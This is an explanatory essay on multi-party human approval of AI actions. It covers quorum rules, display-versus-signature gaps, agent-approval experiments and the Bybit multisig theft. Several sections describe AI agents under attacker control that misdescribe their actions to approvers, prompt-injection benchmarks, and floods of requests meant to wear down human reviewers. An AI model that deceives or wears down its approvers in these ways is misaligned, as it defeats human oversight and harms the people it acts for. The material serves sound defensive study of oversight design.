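# Comprehension and rubber-stamping in multi-party sign-off of AI actions

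## What is multi-party sign-off, and what must a signer understand?

Multi-party sign-off is a rule that two or more designated people must approve an action before it goes ahead. Banks use it for safe-deposit boxes, which open only when two people turn different keys, and armed forces use it for firing nuclear weapons. Office software uses it for much smaller matters. Google's *multi party approvals*, a documentation page for its advertising service, lists three actions that need a second administrator's approval: inviting a user to an account, changing a user's access level, and removing a user. Researchers who worry about AI in government now propose the same kind of rule for actions that AI systems would carry out.

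The people whose approval counts are the signers, and the person or AI system that asks for approval is the requester. The rule is usually a k-of-n quorum, which means that at least k of n designated signers must approve. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the two-person case *dual authorization*. It requires at least two authorized people, "each capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized security procedures" in the task at hand. A second person who can turn a key but can't notice that something is wrong therefore doesn't meet the definition.

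In a hypothetical case, a senior official tells a government AI system to suspend the network access of 12,000 other officials, saying they are security risks. The system cannot carry out the order until three of five signers agree. Google's rule requires one extra administrator to approve removing one person's access to an advertising account, while these three signers would be deciding for 12,000 people. If they decide badly, a large part of the government may be unable to work or to object.

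### From order to execution

The AI system first turns the order into something a computer can run, such as a list of accounts and a command that disables them, and requests permission to run it. The next step is the briefing, which is whatever description, summary or explanation a signer reads before deciding. Hardly anyone will read 12,000 lines of account identifiers, so in practice the briefing is most of what the signers will know. A screen then displays the briefing, perhaps with the command underneath. Each signer forms a judgement, and those who agree add a signature, typically a cryptographic one that only the holder of a particular key can produce. Once software has counted three valid signatures, it releases the command for execution.

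Software can reliably verify the end of this sequence, that three keys signed this exact command, but not whether three people understood it. The signers judged a description on a screen, which may differ from the command or leave out the part that matters.

Designs differ on what happens when signers disagree or stay silent. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a scheme for companies that run AI agents, separates an agent's ability to initiate an operation from the organisation's authority to approve it. A rejected request ends there, and a request that nobody answers in time either ends or waits. A plain 3-of-5 quorum has an odd feature in this respect: two signers can object as strongly as they like and the order still passes on the votes of the other three. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) gives a formal rule that takes account of refusals. It has an approval threshold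 k, a rejection threshold r, and a set of evaluators with a veto:

- reject, if any veto holder rejects or if at least r evaluators reject;
- approve, if no veto holder rejects, fewer than r evaluators reject and at least k approve;
- escalate to a higher level in every other case.

Suppose the five signers work under this rule with k = 3 and r = 2. Three approvals and two refusals now block the suspension, which the plain quorum would have allowed. Two approvals, one refusal and two absences escalate the request, unless the signer who refused holds a veto, in which case it is rejected. For riskier changes, the same design raises k and requires more diversity among the approvers.

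The process also leaves a record. In *ANASSA* (2026), an architecture for AI agents that work with spatial data, the record of a human approval includes the approver's identity and role, the time, the decision and any modification, the evidence the approver viewed, and the version of the plan they approved. The plan version matters if the requester later changes the request. Effect binding technically ties an approval to one exact action, so adding 500 names after the second signature would void both signatures and signing would have to start again.

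### Why a quorum for AI systems

In a government that runs on human labour, an order to shut out 12,000 officials needs many people to carry it out. Lawyers draft the justification, administrators disable the accounts, and managers notice that their staff have lost access. Any of them can refuse, stall or call a journalist. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research group Forethought on how a few people could use AI to seize power, argues that even dictators need others to fight, administer and work for them, which spreads power around. Advanced AI could remove that need, because a leader could replace those people with AI systems loyal to one person. The report focuses mostly on armies of autonomous weapons, but it makes the same argument about civil servants, who can now use discretion in how they carry out an order, or refuse it and blow the whistle. It gives particular attention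 to bodies such as electoral commissions, whose job is to check the executive.

Forethought's later proposals, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, warn more bluntly that once AI systems do the work of officials and soldiers, "nobody will be left to refuse or slow-roll" an illegal order. Their example is South Korea in 2024, where various commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. Forethought thinks this probably prevented something worse. The proposals also count the friction of a large bureaucracy as a check that leaders have never much liked and that AI could remove.

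A quorum can put some of those people back. Forethought's 2025 report suggests, as a candidate rule for military AI, that orders should either pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or "require approval from multiple high-ranking officials with possible judicial vetoes". An appendix adds that large groups of autonomous weapons could act as one coordinated force if their orders had to be "approved by several people before taking effect", with more people for larger changes in strategic objectives and perhaps a chance for a court to veto unlawful orders. The later proposals list "multi-party authorization schemes" among rules that would make it harder to turn autonomous weapons on domestic opposition, along with limits on how much force one person can command and geofencing, which confines a weapon to a set area.

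Forethought presents these as sketches and acknowledges "significant uncertainty" in the 2025 report about which specific rules would work best. Both passages specify how many approvals are required, but not what the approving officials would see or how anyone would know that they had understood it.

That gap matters more for a quorum than it did for the old arrangement. Three or five signers replace the hundreds of people whose cooperation the order used to need. None of those people had to understand the whole plan, because an administrator who found a judge's name on her part of the list could raise the alarm about that name alone. People close to the work also saw its effects directly. Because signers are few and see a description of the work instead, each has to understand much more of the whole than any single clerk or soldier did.

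### Accomplices and errors

A quorum serves two separate purposes. One is to make abuse require more accomplices. A leader who wants to purge 12,000 officials must win over three signers and cannot simply give the order. The other is to catch errors and deception, which can occur even when nobody in charge has bad intentions. For example, the AI system may have matched the wrong names to a list of suspects or described its own request misleadingly.

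A signer who does not understand the request serves neither purpose well. If the signers cannot tell a purge from a routine security measure, the leader needs only three people who trust the briefing, rather than knowing accomplices. Errors get through just as easily, since noticing one requires some idea of what a correct request would look like. Adding more signatures is a weak remedy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how protective measures fail, argues that the number of checks alone provides little assurance, because checks that share a model, a data source or a mistaken assumption may fail together. Five signers who read the same misleading briefing can all make the same mistake (a common-cause failure), so a quorum offers much less protection than it would if they erred independently. The same analysis holds that reviewers need "sufficient information and a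 practical ability to refuse".

A signer who doesn't understand the action still has some value. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for AI agents, assigns human approval at least three functions: it interrupts the action, lets a person confirm that the action matches their real intent, and records the result in an audit trail. Only the confirmation depends on understanding. The interruption delays the action, perhaps by a few hours, during which one of the 12,000 may hear of the plan. The audit trail gives a later court or parliamentary inquiry names and times. The signer is also a witness, which matters if takeovers typically require secrecy, as Forethought argues in its later proposals.

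I would be a mistake to lean on these benefits too heavily, though.

A signer who did not understand the action can report little about it later as a witness. The record can also help the wrong side, because a leader accused of a purge can point to three valid signatures as proof of due process.

### What an informed signer knows

The simplest form of approval is a box with the question "allow this action?" and two buttons. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that such a box reproduces an old security problem, the confused deputy, in a person. In the original problem, another party tricks a program into using the program's authority on that party's behalf. The person who presses "allow" is in the same position because he cannot see what authority he is lending.

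To see it, a signer in the case of the 12,000 officials would need to know at least the following:

- What will happen. "Suspend network access" could mean a blocked login. It could also mean no email, no telephone and a dead door pass, for a day or until further notice.
- To whom. The figure of 12,000 is only a count. If the list takes in most of the electoral commission, or every auditor now investigating the official who gave the order, it is a very different action from one that falls evenly across the ministries.
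- Under what authority. The signer needs to know who gave the order, which law permits it, and whether that law reaches people against whom there is only a suspicion.
- With what alternatives. Perhaps the evidence is strong for 40 people and thin for the rest, and the system could suspend the 40 and monitor the others. A signer who sees only "approve" and "refuse" may never think of it.
- Whether anyone can undo it. Administrators can restore a login in minutes. They cannot give back the week in which the officials would have certified an election.

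A signer needs to know how the system drew up the list and to have some way of testing part of it, but doesn't need to check every case. Checking 12,000 names at one minute each would take each signer 200 hours, or five working weeks.

### Four ways to sign without understanding

Signers can fall short of this in four ways. All four can result in the same three valid signatures, so an investigator cannot tell which one occurred by counting approvals. A remedy for one may not help with the others.

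A signer's screen may not match the command they are approving. For example, it might show a request to close 12,000 dormant accounts when the command would disable 12,000 active ones. Care and expertise help little if the signer has no other way to see the command. In 2025, signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved a $1.5 billion theft while their screens showed a routine transfer.

A signer may also see accurate information without understanding it. For example, the screen may correctly show the command, the account numbers and a risk score for each official, but the signer doesn't know how the system computes the score or what a high one means. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a person can oversee an agent only if he can follow its decisions, however many there are and however fast they come, and also understand them. Groups of agents can make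 both harder, since actions and messages multiply with the number of agents and the reasons for an outcome may be scattered across their exchanges.

A signer who could understand a request may not look at it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a user with dozens of agents that make thousands of decisions a day, who begins to approve requests by reflex. The paper uses "consent fatigue" to mean approval fatigue, the decline in attention to each request as requests multiply. The result is rubber-stamping, which means approving without a judgement that could have led to refusal. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* would reserve fresh approval for high-consequence actions such as payments, deletions and changes of permission (the suspension of 12,000 accounts would qualify). But it treats the right frequency as an unsolved problem, because too many prompts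 lead to mechanical approval, while with too few the prompt may arrive after an irreversible step.

Finally, the signer may answer the wrong question. He carefully reads an accurate briefing, confirms that the order came from the proper office in the proper form, and signs. He assumes that someone else is responsible for deciding whether the order is lawful, or whether 12,000 people should lose their access on this evidence. This can happen under NIST's definition, in which signers are supposed to detect incorrect or unauthorized *procedures*, because an unlawful purge can follow every procedure correctly. The signer needs someone to tell him, before he signs, which question he is supposed to answer, and a better screen or a lighter workload would not change his decision.

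## Does the screen show what the signature authorizes?

Cryptographic signatures don't prevent a mismatch between the screen and the command. A signature ties a person's key to a string of bits, and people cannot read bits, so a program has to turn them into text first. The signer depends on that program to show the command accurately, often without knowing it.

### From bits to a picture

When one of the signers in the case of the 12,000 officials approves the order, roughly the following happens:

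1. Software encodes the order as a string of bits.
2. A display program interprets the bits and draws letters and numbers on a screen.
3. The signer reads the screen and agrees.
4. A hash function condenses the bits into a short number, the digest. If anyone changes even one bit of the order, the digest comes out completely different.
5. The signer's device combines the digest with the signer's private key to produce the signature.
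6. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly these bits.

The signer judges the picture from step 2, but the signature covers the bits from step 1. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the bits since signing, but it doesn't show what was on the screen.

The same document can look different on different machines because of fonts. A font assigns shapes to character codes, so the same codes can produce different text if a computer substitutes another font. Alsaid and Mitchell, in *Dynamic content attacks on digital signatures*, cite earlier work in which font substitution gave one document different meanings on different computers. FSFLA (2024), a Latin American free-software foundation, describes a similar fault in PDF files, where most viewers display text in a certain font normally but some printers shrink it to a thousandth of the intended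 size. Someone who reads a printed copy of a contract before signing the file could therefore agree to a clause that was too small to see on paper.

Documents can also contain active content, such as small programs or formulas that run when someone opens the file. Kain, Smith and Asokan (2002), in *Digital Signatures and Electronic Documents*, built files in common office, PDF and email formats whose visible text depended on the date, the viewer's computer, the viewer's actions, or a remote file that the author could edit later. In one scenario, an expense form shows modest sums to the manager who signs it and larger sums to the clerk who pays. Many common signing products still accepted signatures on such files, although some did not.

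A document can hide content without containing a program. Scheibelhofer (2001), in *What You See Is What You Sign*, gives the example of white text on a white background. PDFs have had subtler problems. In 2019 researchers showed that they could modify signed PDFs without invalidating the signature, and the makers of PDF viewers fixed those flaws. Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann, in *Shadow Attacks*, then introduced a new class of attack that hides content in a PDF and reveals it after someone has signed. An attacker who controls the page that displays the request, as the thieves at Bybit did, doesn't need to exploit the document format.

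The remote file matters most for AI systems, because commands often refer to data stored elsewhere. Suppose the command is "suspend every account on the current risk list". A screen that works correctly can show this short command in full. But if the list holds 40 names when the signers approve and 12,000 when the command runs, all three signatures remain valid. The standard for signing XML documents, which Alsaid and Mitchell discuss, addresses this by having signers also sign any external content the document depends on. In this example, each signature would also have to cover the 40 names.

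### "What you see is what you sign"

Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen coined the phrase, with a question mark at the end, in 1998 while working on legally binding digital signatures for European projects. Landrock founded the company Cryptomathic, and Pedersen was its chief technology officer. Cryptomathic's page *What is WYSIWYS?* explains the phrase as the ability to demonstrate that the text on the signer's screen is authentic and that the user can sign only if nobody has tampered with the document.

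*Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* (Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, 2005) argues that the phrase "what you see is what you sign" is "intrinsically wrong", because a signer signs bits and sees only one of many possible representations of them. Showing the raw data doesn't help. As Scheibelhofer had already pointed out, even a display of ones and zeros depends on somebody's decision that the character "1" stands for a set bit, and few signers could make sense of it anyway.

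Lioy and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker requirement. The display program and the signing device must first receive the same string of bits, which good system design can ensure. Then let F_S stand for everything the signer's computer does to turn a document into a picture, and F_V for what a later reader's computer does. The requirement is

F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc),

where ≡ means that the two pictures have the same meaning. This has to hold whenever anyone checks the signature, on any machine. The pictures needn't look identical: an order that arrives by fax in poor quality is still the same order as long as the recipient can read all of it unambiguously. What counts as "the same meaning" remains open, and Lioy and colleagues themselves say that someone would first have to model F_S and F_V mathematically. So this is more a statement of the goal than a test that an engineer could run.

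The goal also needs some adjustment for the approval of AI actions. A computer will execute the signed command, so what each signer sees has to match what the command will do. If one of three signers sees dormant accounts on screen and another sees active ones, their signatures on the same bits record decisions about different things.

### What a trusted display can settle

Some remedies restrict what people may sign. Alsaid and Mitchell review several, and each has drawbacks. Switching off active content can make a document useless. Allowing only plain text rules out most formats. They think signing a picture of the document works well, but it takes away flexibility and produces larger files.

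Scheibelhofer's approach, which separates content from presentation, is closer to what a quorum needs. The document holds only data, such as the price and the parties in a sales contract, and a separate file called a stylesheet determines how each item appears. A ministry could certify one stylesheet for all sales contracts of a given type. The person drafting a contract would then fill in the data but have no influence over how it looks on the other party's screen. This is a trusted display, meaning a screen whose content comes from components that the requester cannot alter. If the requester is an AI system, the display program has to run somewhere the system cannot write to.

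Such a display can show the signer which action the signature will permit, if the rest of the machine can be trusted. Scheibelhofer notes that the software relies on the operating system to draw the text correctly, and that compromised hardware could send the smart card different data from what the user saw.

The screen cannot show whether the action is right, because it displays a list of the wrong people as accurately as a correct one. It also can't ensure that the signer understands the list. However, Scheibelhofer proposed checking the reader as well as the machine, for example by warning users when a document requires specialist education they lack.

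### How payment law ties a code to an amount

European payment law applies a narrow version of these ideas to a very large number of transactions. When a customer pays online, the bank often requires strong customer authentication, which combines at least two of three things: something the customer knows, something she has, and something she is. This produces an authentication code. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) also requires dynamic linking: the bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, the code must be specific to both, and any change to either must invalidate the code.

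If a tenant approves €900 to her landlord and malicious software then replaces the landlord's account with a thief's, the code no longer works. The bank must also protect the integrity of the information on the payer's screen, since otherwise the software could show the landlord's name while the code covered the thief's account. Banks must not accept a code more than once, and a breach of one element, such as the password, must not compromise the reliability of the others.

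The rule fixes two facts about a payment, the amount and the payee, but leaves some room in both. The European Banking Authority's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, an official answer to a question about the rule, states that the regulation does not specify how to identify the payee, and that an account number can be used. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total amount and the payees, but not to how much each payee gets.

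An account number on a screen protects the payer only if she compares it with the right one. AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues tested this in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, using a simulated online bank that texted participants the payment details and an approval code. The messages were always accurate, but attacks still succeeded in 21% of cases when they altered at least five digits of the account number, and in 61% when they altered only one.

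The text message also has to reach the payer over a channel the attacker doesn't control. In 2012, the Eurograbber malware infected both the computers and the phones of about 30,000 customers of European banks that used this method, and the attackers stole more than €36 million from those customers.

A new Payment Services Regulation was still going through the legislature in late 2026. It also covers strong authentication, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to none, with a vote in Parliament still to come.

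### Four properties of an approval for an AI agent

In *Approve What, Exactly?* (October 2026), Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill apply the payment rule to AI agents, which now often pause for approval before they send money, delete files or email outsiders. They assume that an attacker completely controls the agent, including the computer it runs on and every chat channel it can write to. An approval then protects the user only if the attacker cannot produce it through the agent and it commits to exactly the action that executes. They break this down into seven properties, four of which matter most here.

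- Independence from the agent. Nothing within the agent's reach can read, forge, answer, overlay or replay the approval. A "yes" typed into the agent's own chat window fails, because the agent can write there too.
- Effect binding. The system converts the requested action into a standard description Δ, which includes every argument, and computes its digest h(Δ). The signer's device signs a message that commits to this digest. If an action Δ′ later executes under the approval, then h(Δ′) must equal the approved digest.
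- Single use. Each approval has an expiry time and a number that never recurs, and it permits at most one execution.
- Trusted rendering. Trusted code computes everything on the approval card from Δ, except for one box that it labels as the agent's own, unverified explanation. Two different actions must always produce two different cards.

The remaining properties concern a record that outsiders can verify, limits on approvals that cover later actions, and resistance to floods of requests.

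Kodathala and colleagues then built ASU (Agent Step-Up), a system with all seven, to compare with weaker designs. The agent sends its request to a gateway on a separate machine. The gateway stores the standard description and generates a card, which the user opens on her phone. If she agrees, the phone signs. When the agent later asks for the action to be carried out, the gateway executes the stored description and ignores whatever the agent has sent since. If the agent submits a different version, the gateway refuses it.

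In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email a weekly report to her boss. The agent, which an attacker controls, adds a blind copy to the attacker's address and describes the email accurately except for leaving out the copy. An approver who sees only this description has no sign that anything is wrong. The gateway's card lists both recipients in its title, gives the number of recipients on another line, and puts the agent's description in the box for unverified text. Kodathala and colleagues showed both versions to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved the email when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the card. One model had said from the description that the action matched the request exactly, but it refused the email on the card because the user had never asked for the second recipient.

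### What binding and rendering each prevented

Every approver in the study was a language model or a simulated person whose error rates the researchers had assumed, so the figures below don't measure how often real people catch attacks. The twelve kinds of attack worked by misrepresenting the action, changing or reusing it after approval, producing an approval without the user, or getting around the limits on when and how often the system requests approval.

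Effect binding gave the clearest result. Attacks that changed or reused the action after approval always succeeded when the user had approved a session in general terms, and never succeeded against ASU. Kodathala and colleagues also proved the binding and single-use properties with Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols for possible attacks. The proof of binding rests on three assumptions: the approver decides from the trusted part of the card, only the real user can register the first key, and the page that displays the card is honest. When they dropped any one of these, Tamarin found the attack they expected. The honest page has to be an assumption because a phone's passkey signs a number without displaying what the number stands for. The gap between bits and picture therefore remains, but it is confined to the page, which somebody has to protect.

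Binding doesn't help if the approver agrees to the wrong action. To measure how often this happens, the researchers used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which planted instructions are meant to divert an agent from its task. They ran 609 combinations of a task and an attack, and each time had the agent claim to be doing what the user had asked. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against two kinds of simulated approver.

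| What the approver sees | Approver compares the displayed action with the task | Approver believes the agent's text wherever there is any |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's description only | 54% | 54% |
| Payee and amount only | 5% | 18% |
| Full trusted card, with the agent's explanation | 3% | 54% |
| Full trusted card, without the explanation | 3% | 5% |

Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that the approver in the first column of results is better than any real person, because it compares everything and never makes a mistake. The last 3% are actions that the system's policy allows without asking anyone. The full card doesn't help the credulous approver unless someone removes the agent's explanation from it. Showing only the payee and amount, as in payment law, does fairly well here. But in a test with honest descriptions and a simulated person who sometimes overlooks details, it let 20% of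 attacks through, compared with 6% for the full card. The shorter display never showed an extra recipient or a changed message.

The trusted card worked best with the language models as approvers. The 15 models, from nine companies, judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked slightly suspicious, such as a large payment the user had asked for. They caught 30% of the attacks from the agent's description and 98% from the trusted card. Every model caught more attacks with the card, and the worst caught 90%. The detection rate was lowest, at 88%, when the altered value was in plain view and looked plausible. The agent's explanation did not measurably worsen these models' decisions, though it did worsen those of the simulated credulous approver. Removing the explanation changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model.

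The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the card, compared with none when they saw only the agent's description. Most of these refusals occurred because the test material used placeholder text instead of real messages. The card displayed the placeholder, and 88 of the 103 refusals cited it as a reason. Without those, the false refusal rate would have been about 2%. I still expect some false refusals in practice, since a fuller card gives a cautious approver more to object to.

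All the approvers, real or simulated, knew what the user had asked for and had to notice when the action departed from it. That covers an AI system that deceives its user, but not a senior official who orders a purge that is carried out exactly as ordered. The request and the action would match, and the study explicitly excludes harmful actions that a person knowingly approves from a truthful display.

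### Second devices and floods of requests

Contrary to the usual intuition, the second device itself made no measurable difference. When the researchers replaced the phone with an equally trustworthy card on the agent's own computer, without a signature, the results were identical throughout AgentDojo and in 137 of 140 comparisons in a separate set of scripted attacks. The other three differed because only the phone version offered an option to approve similar actions in advance.

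The experiments' design more or less guaranteed this, because no attack in them took over the computer's display. One argument for a second device is that a real attacker might do so. Another is that a signature from the phone lets an outsider verify later who approved what. For a quorum that may have to answer to a court, the second argument seems strong enough by itself.

The full design was still vulnerable to floods of requests, in which the agent submits up to 30 different harmful requests in one session to get one approved. Without limits on the number of requests, this attack always succeeded against a simulated person who sometimes misses details. When the system allowed only one open request at a time and locked the agent out after three refusals, the attack still succeeded 45 to 60% of the time. These limits reduce the number of attempts but don't make the person more likely to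 notice a harmful request.

Asking less often might help, though the evidence is thin. Another simulation assumed that each request made the next approval more likely. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system asked about everything, 62% when it asked about nothing, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. The ranking changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, so these numbers illustrate a trade-off and shouldn't guide policy.

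### What existing software does

Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten agent runtimes, which are software packages for building and running agents. They could measure effect binding in eight. Three bound the approval firmly to the action, and one did so partially. In the other four, after approval, someone with access to the paused task, its stored history or a later processing step could change what ran. They could test flooding in seven runtimes, none of which limited the number of requests within a run. Based on the documentation and code, they concluded that none of the ten produced an approval record that an outsider could verify.

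Developers can close several of these gaps themselves, and better designs exist. Google's protocol for payments by agents and a Microsoft design for approvals both resisted the attacks on binding. Most of the attacks that succeeded against existing designs involved what the approver sees, which is also harder to scale than binding. A digest can cover 12,000 names as easily as one, but a card that lists every target, as ASU's does, would run to hundreds of screens, so in practice the trusted code would have to summarize. It could count the accounts. To show how many belong to the electoral commission, it would have to look them up in a staff directory that the requesting AI system cannot edit.

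## How did the signers at Bybit approve a $1.5 billion theft?

On 21 February 2025, three executives of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit signed what they believed was a routine transfer between two of the company's own accounts. Their signatures gave thieves control of one of those accounts, which held about $1.5 billion. The FBI blamed hackers backed by the North Korean government. Investigators later reconstructed what the signers saw and what they signed.

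### The transfer the signers expected

Bybit kept a large reserve of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a "cold wallet", an account whose keys stay offline. Every two or three weeks, staff used it to top up an account for daily business. The Spanish-language news site CriptoNoticias summarized a livestream in which Ben Zhou, the chief executive, described the procedure. The transfer on the night of the theft was for about 13,000 of the more than 400,000 ether in the wallet.

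The cold wallet was a smart contract, a program that runs on the Ethereum network, and it released funds only after three valid signatures. Zhou, who signed last, was at home in Singapore and needed two other executives to sign, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times interview.

All the signers used the same web page, supplied by an outside company called Safe. The page showed the proposed transaction and passed it to each signer's hardware wallet, a small device that holds the private key and produces the signature. The device has its own screen so that a signer can check a transaction even when the computer is compromised.

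### What the page showed and what the devices received

Attackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer and altered the page. The altered page displayed the intended transfer but sent the devices a different operation, according to an examination of its code for the security firm NCC Group (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*).

| | On the page | On the devices |
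|---|---|---|
| Action | Send ether | Run the attackers' program inside the wallet |
| Amount | About 13,000 ether | Zero |
| Destination | Another Bybit wallet | A contract the attackers had written |
| Result | The rest of the ether stays in place | The attackers control the whole wallet |

The operation was a delegate call, which meant that the wallet ran another program's code as if it were the wallet's own. Unlike in an ordinary call, that code could change the wallet's stored settings. One setting specified which program controlled the wallet, and the attackers' code changed it to specify their own program. CertiK, a blockchain security firm, notes that the attackers had named their function "transfer", so that the data resembled an ordinary payment.

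The thieves then withdrew everything without needing another signature. Half an hour after Zhou signed, Bybit's chief financial officer called to tell him that the ether was gone.

All three signatures were valid, and the network executed exactly the operation they covered. Effect binding was therefore intact, and the failure was in what the signers could see.

### What the signers checked

Zhou checked the web address, and it was Safe's real one. His Ledger device then showed a block of code instead of a clear destination. CriptoNoticias reported that he looked at the code, though not in full detail. CertiK, describing the same livestream, reported that he did not verify the data on the device at all.

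A few days later, Bybit said the attack had let the thieves "totally deceive signers". In *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, published by Communications of the ACM, an investigator at the analysis company Chainalysis put more of the responsibility on the signers, saying they had approved the transaction without verifying the full details on the device. Both accounts can be true, because the page was false and the devices held the evidence. But Zhou is the only signer whose own description they include, so it is unclear what the other two looked at.

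It is also unclear how much a closer look would have helped. Rivas and colleagues recreated both requests on equipment that can display each field of a transaction separately. The requests differed in a few long strings of code and in one digit, which was 0 for an ordinary call and 1 for a delegate call. Bybit had made a legitimate delegate call in January, so even a signer who knew what the digit meant might have accepted it. On equipment without this feature, the signer would have had to approve data he could not read.

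Rivas and colleagues think reviewing the data could have prevented the theft, while the security firm Trail of Bits considers the change nearly impossible for most users to detect. Checking the destination address was probably the signers' best chance of detecting it. Comparing two addresses requires no programming knowledge, but the signer needs the correct address from a source other than the page and a device that legibly displays the transaction's actual destination.

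Blind signing, or approving data that one cannot read, is common. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) argues that engineers designed wallet signatures for computers to verify, not for people to interpret. Private users lose money this way too. Four Pillars, a cryptocurrency research firm, cites a count of 106,106 people who lost about $84 million in 2025 to phishing that emptied their wallets. Attackers often present a permission to withdraw tokens as a harmless login.

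### Why three signatures protected no better than one

In the first hours after the theft, many researchers assumed that the attackers had infected the signers' computers. The Block's *How the largest crypto exchange hack happened* (2025) pointed out that this would have been difficult, because the attackers would have had to identify every signer, infect each device and fool each person without anyone noticing. Under that theory, they would have had to break into another device for each additional signer.

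In an interim report described in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025), the forensic firm Sygnia found the same altered code on every machine used to start and sign the transaction, and no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself. The signers had all loaded the code from Safe, so one alteration deceived all three of them. A fourth or fifth signer using the same page would have seen the same false transfer.

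The quorum still prevented any single executive, or a thief with one stolen key, from taking the money. But once the first signer had believed the page, the other two had no new information. The earlier signatures may even have reassured the last signer, Zhou, who CriptoNoticias suggests trusted the multi-signature process. The signers were senior staff, as S&P Global (2025) notes, but their seniority didn't help because being senior doesn't mean someone can read contract code.

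Unlike the page, the signers' three devices received the real operation, but they showed it in a form the signers couldn't understand. If even one screen had read "replace the program that controls this wallet", that signer could have stopped and called the others.

### The check that would have exposed the difference

Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* recommends that signers recompute the transaction's digest on a separate, secure computer and compare it byte by byte with the one on the device. At Bybit, the separate computer would have produced the digest of a 13,000-ether transfer, which would not have matched the one on the devices, and a signer could have noticed the mismatch without knowing what a delegate call is.

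The comparison shows that something is wrong but not what, so the signer has to treat any mismatch as a reason to stop. He also needs a source other than the suspect page for the intended transfer details. Trail of Bits, writing from outside Bybit, infers that the signers probably had only one interface to check against. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026), an analysis of three large thefts, likewise finds that Bybit had too little independent verification before approval.

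The separate computer matters because attackers who control a signer's usual computer can change what it displays. Radiant Capital, a lending service, lost about $50 million in October 2024 after its developers checked a transaction on Safe's page and in a simulation of its effects. Both looked normal because the attackers controlled the computers that displayed them.

Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) estimates that a rigorous check takes several minutes per transaction and says that few users, if any, do it routinely. It calls such checking an impossible burden for ordinary people. That seems right for someone who signs several small transactions a day, but less so for Bybit. If three signers had each taken ten minutes to check each of 26 transfers a year, they would have spent a total of 13 hours a year to protect more than a billion dollars.

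Other safeguards don't depend on signers reading the transaction. Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet that can only make transfers, or an internal service that tests each transaction against fixed rules. Safe said a delay on changes to the wallet's configuration could have prevented the theft. With any of these, the software could have blocked or delayed the operation even though three people had approved it.

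### Readable signing since the theft

Rivas and colleagues confirmed that Safe's servers now reject a proposed transaction if its signature doesn't match its details. An attacker who controls the web page could still change what it displays, so most later work has focused on making the signing device's own screen readable.

An older format, EIP-712, let wallets show a transaction as labelled fields. This was not enough at Bybit because the important instruction was nested inside one of the fields, as a string of code that the device could not interpret. A newer format, ERC-7730, adds a separate file called a descriptor, which specifies the contract and function it applies to, what the function does, and how to present each value. Instead of "amountIn: 500000000000000000" and several similar lines, the user might read that she is swapping 0.5 ether for at least 800 US dollar coins, and when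 the swap expires.

Ledger proposed the format in February 2024, a year before the theft. The Ethereum Foundation and a group of wallet makers and security firms launched it as a shared standard on 12 May 2026. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026), the Foundation's announcement, presents it as a way to end blind signing and names Bybit among the losses that blind signing contributed to. Anyone, including a dishonest developer, can submit a descriptor to a public registry, so independent reviewers can vouch for its accuracy and each wallet decides which reviewers to trust.

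Four Pillars argues that the standard could have stopped the Bybit theft only if the signers had read the description on their devices, because the attackers could have falsified any text on the web page. Even then, the devices might not have been able to explain the operation. The attackers' contract was three days old, and no trustworthy reviewer would have vouched for a descriptor of it. The screen might have shown only that the wallet was about to run an unknown program. That should be enough for signers to refuse, provided they rarely see such a message in normal work.

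Signers will probably encounter blind signing often for some time. On 7 May 2026, Four Pillars counted 346 descriptors from 44 projects, including some of the most heavily used, but those projects accounted for only a small fraction of the contracts in active use. A contributor to *EIP-7730*, a public discussion of the standard, expects falling back on blind signing to be extremely common for many years. Ledger is stricter in one part of its own software. Its *Clear sign your Earn smart contracts* says the company will reject a developer's app with even one unreadable call.

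These figures measure how many descriptions exist. They don't show what share of signatures people now make from readable text, or whether people who have the text refuse more bad transactions.

A readable screen can also have faults. *Crypto Hardware Wallet Firm Ledger Addresses Ethereum App Signing Flaw* (Faridi, 2026) describes a weakness in some of Ledger's readable signing processes. While the user was reviewing a transaction, a malicious application could send competing commands and interfere with the data waiting for signature. This was a failure of effect binding in a product meant to fix the display, and Ledger has addressed it.

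### No human signer at Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* attributes the theft to North Korean hackers and points to evidence that they compromised the systems that sign payments. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, summarizes the company's investigation, which found that the attackers had deceived employees over several months to get inside. But they did not trick any of those employees into approving the payments.

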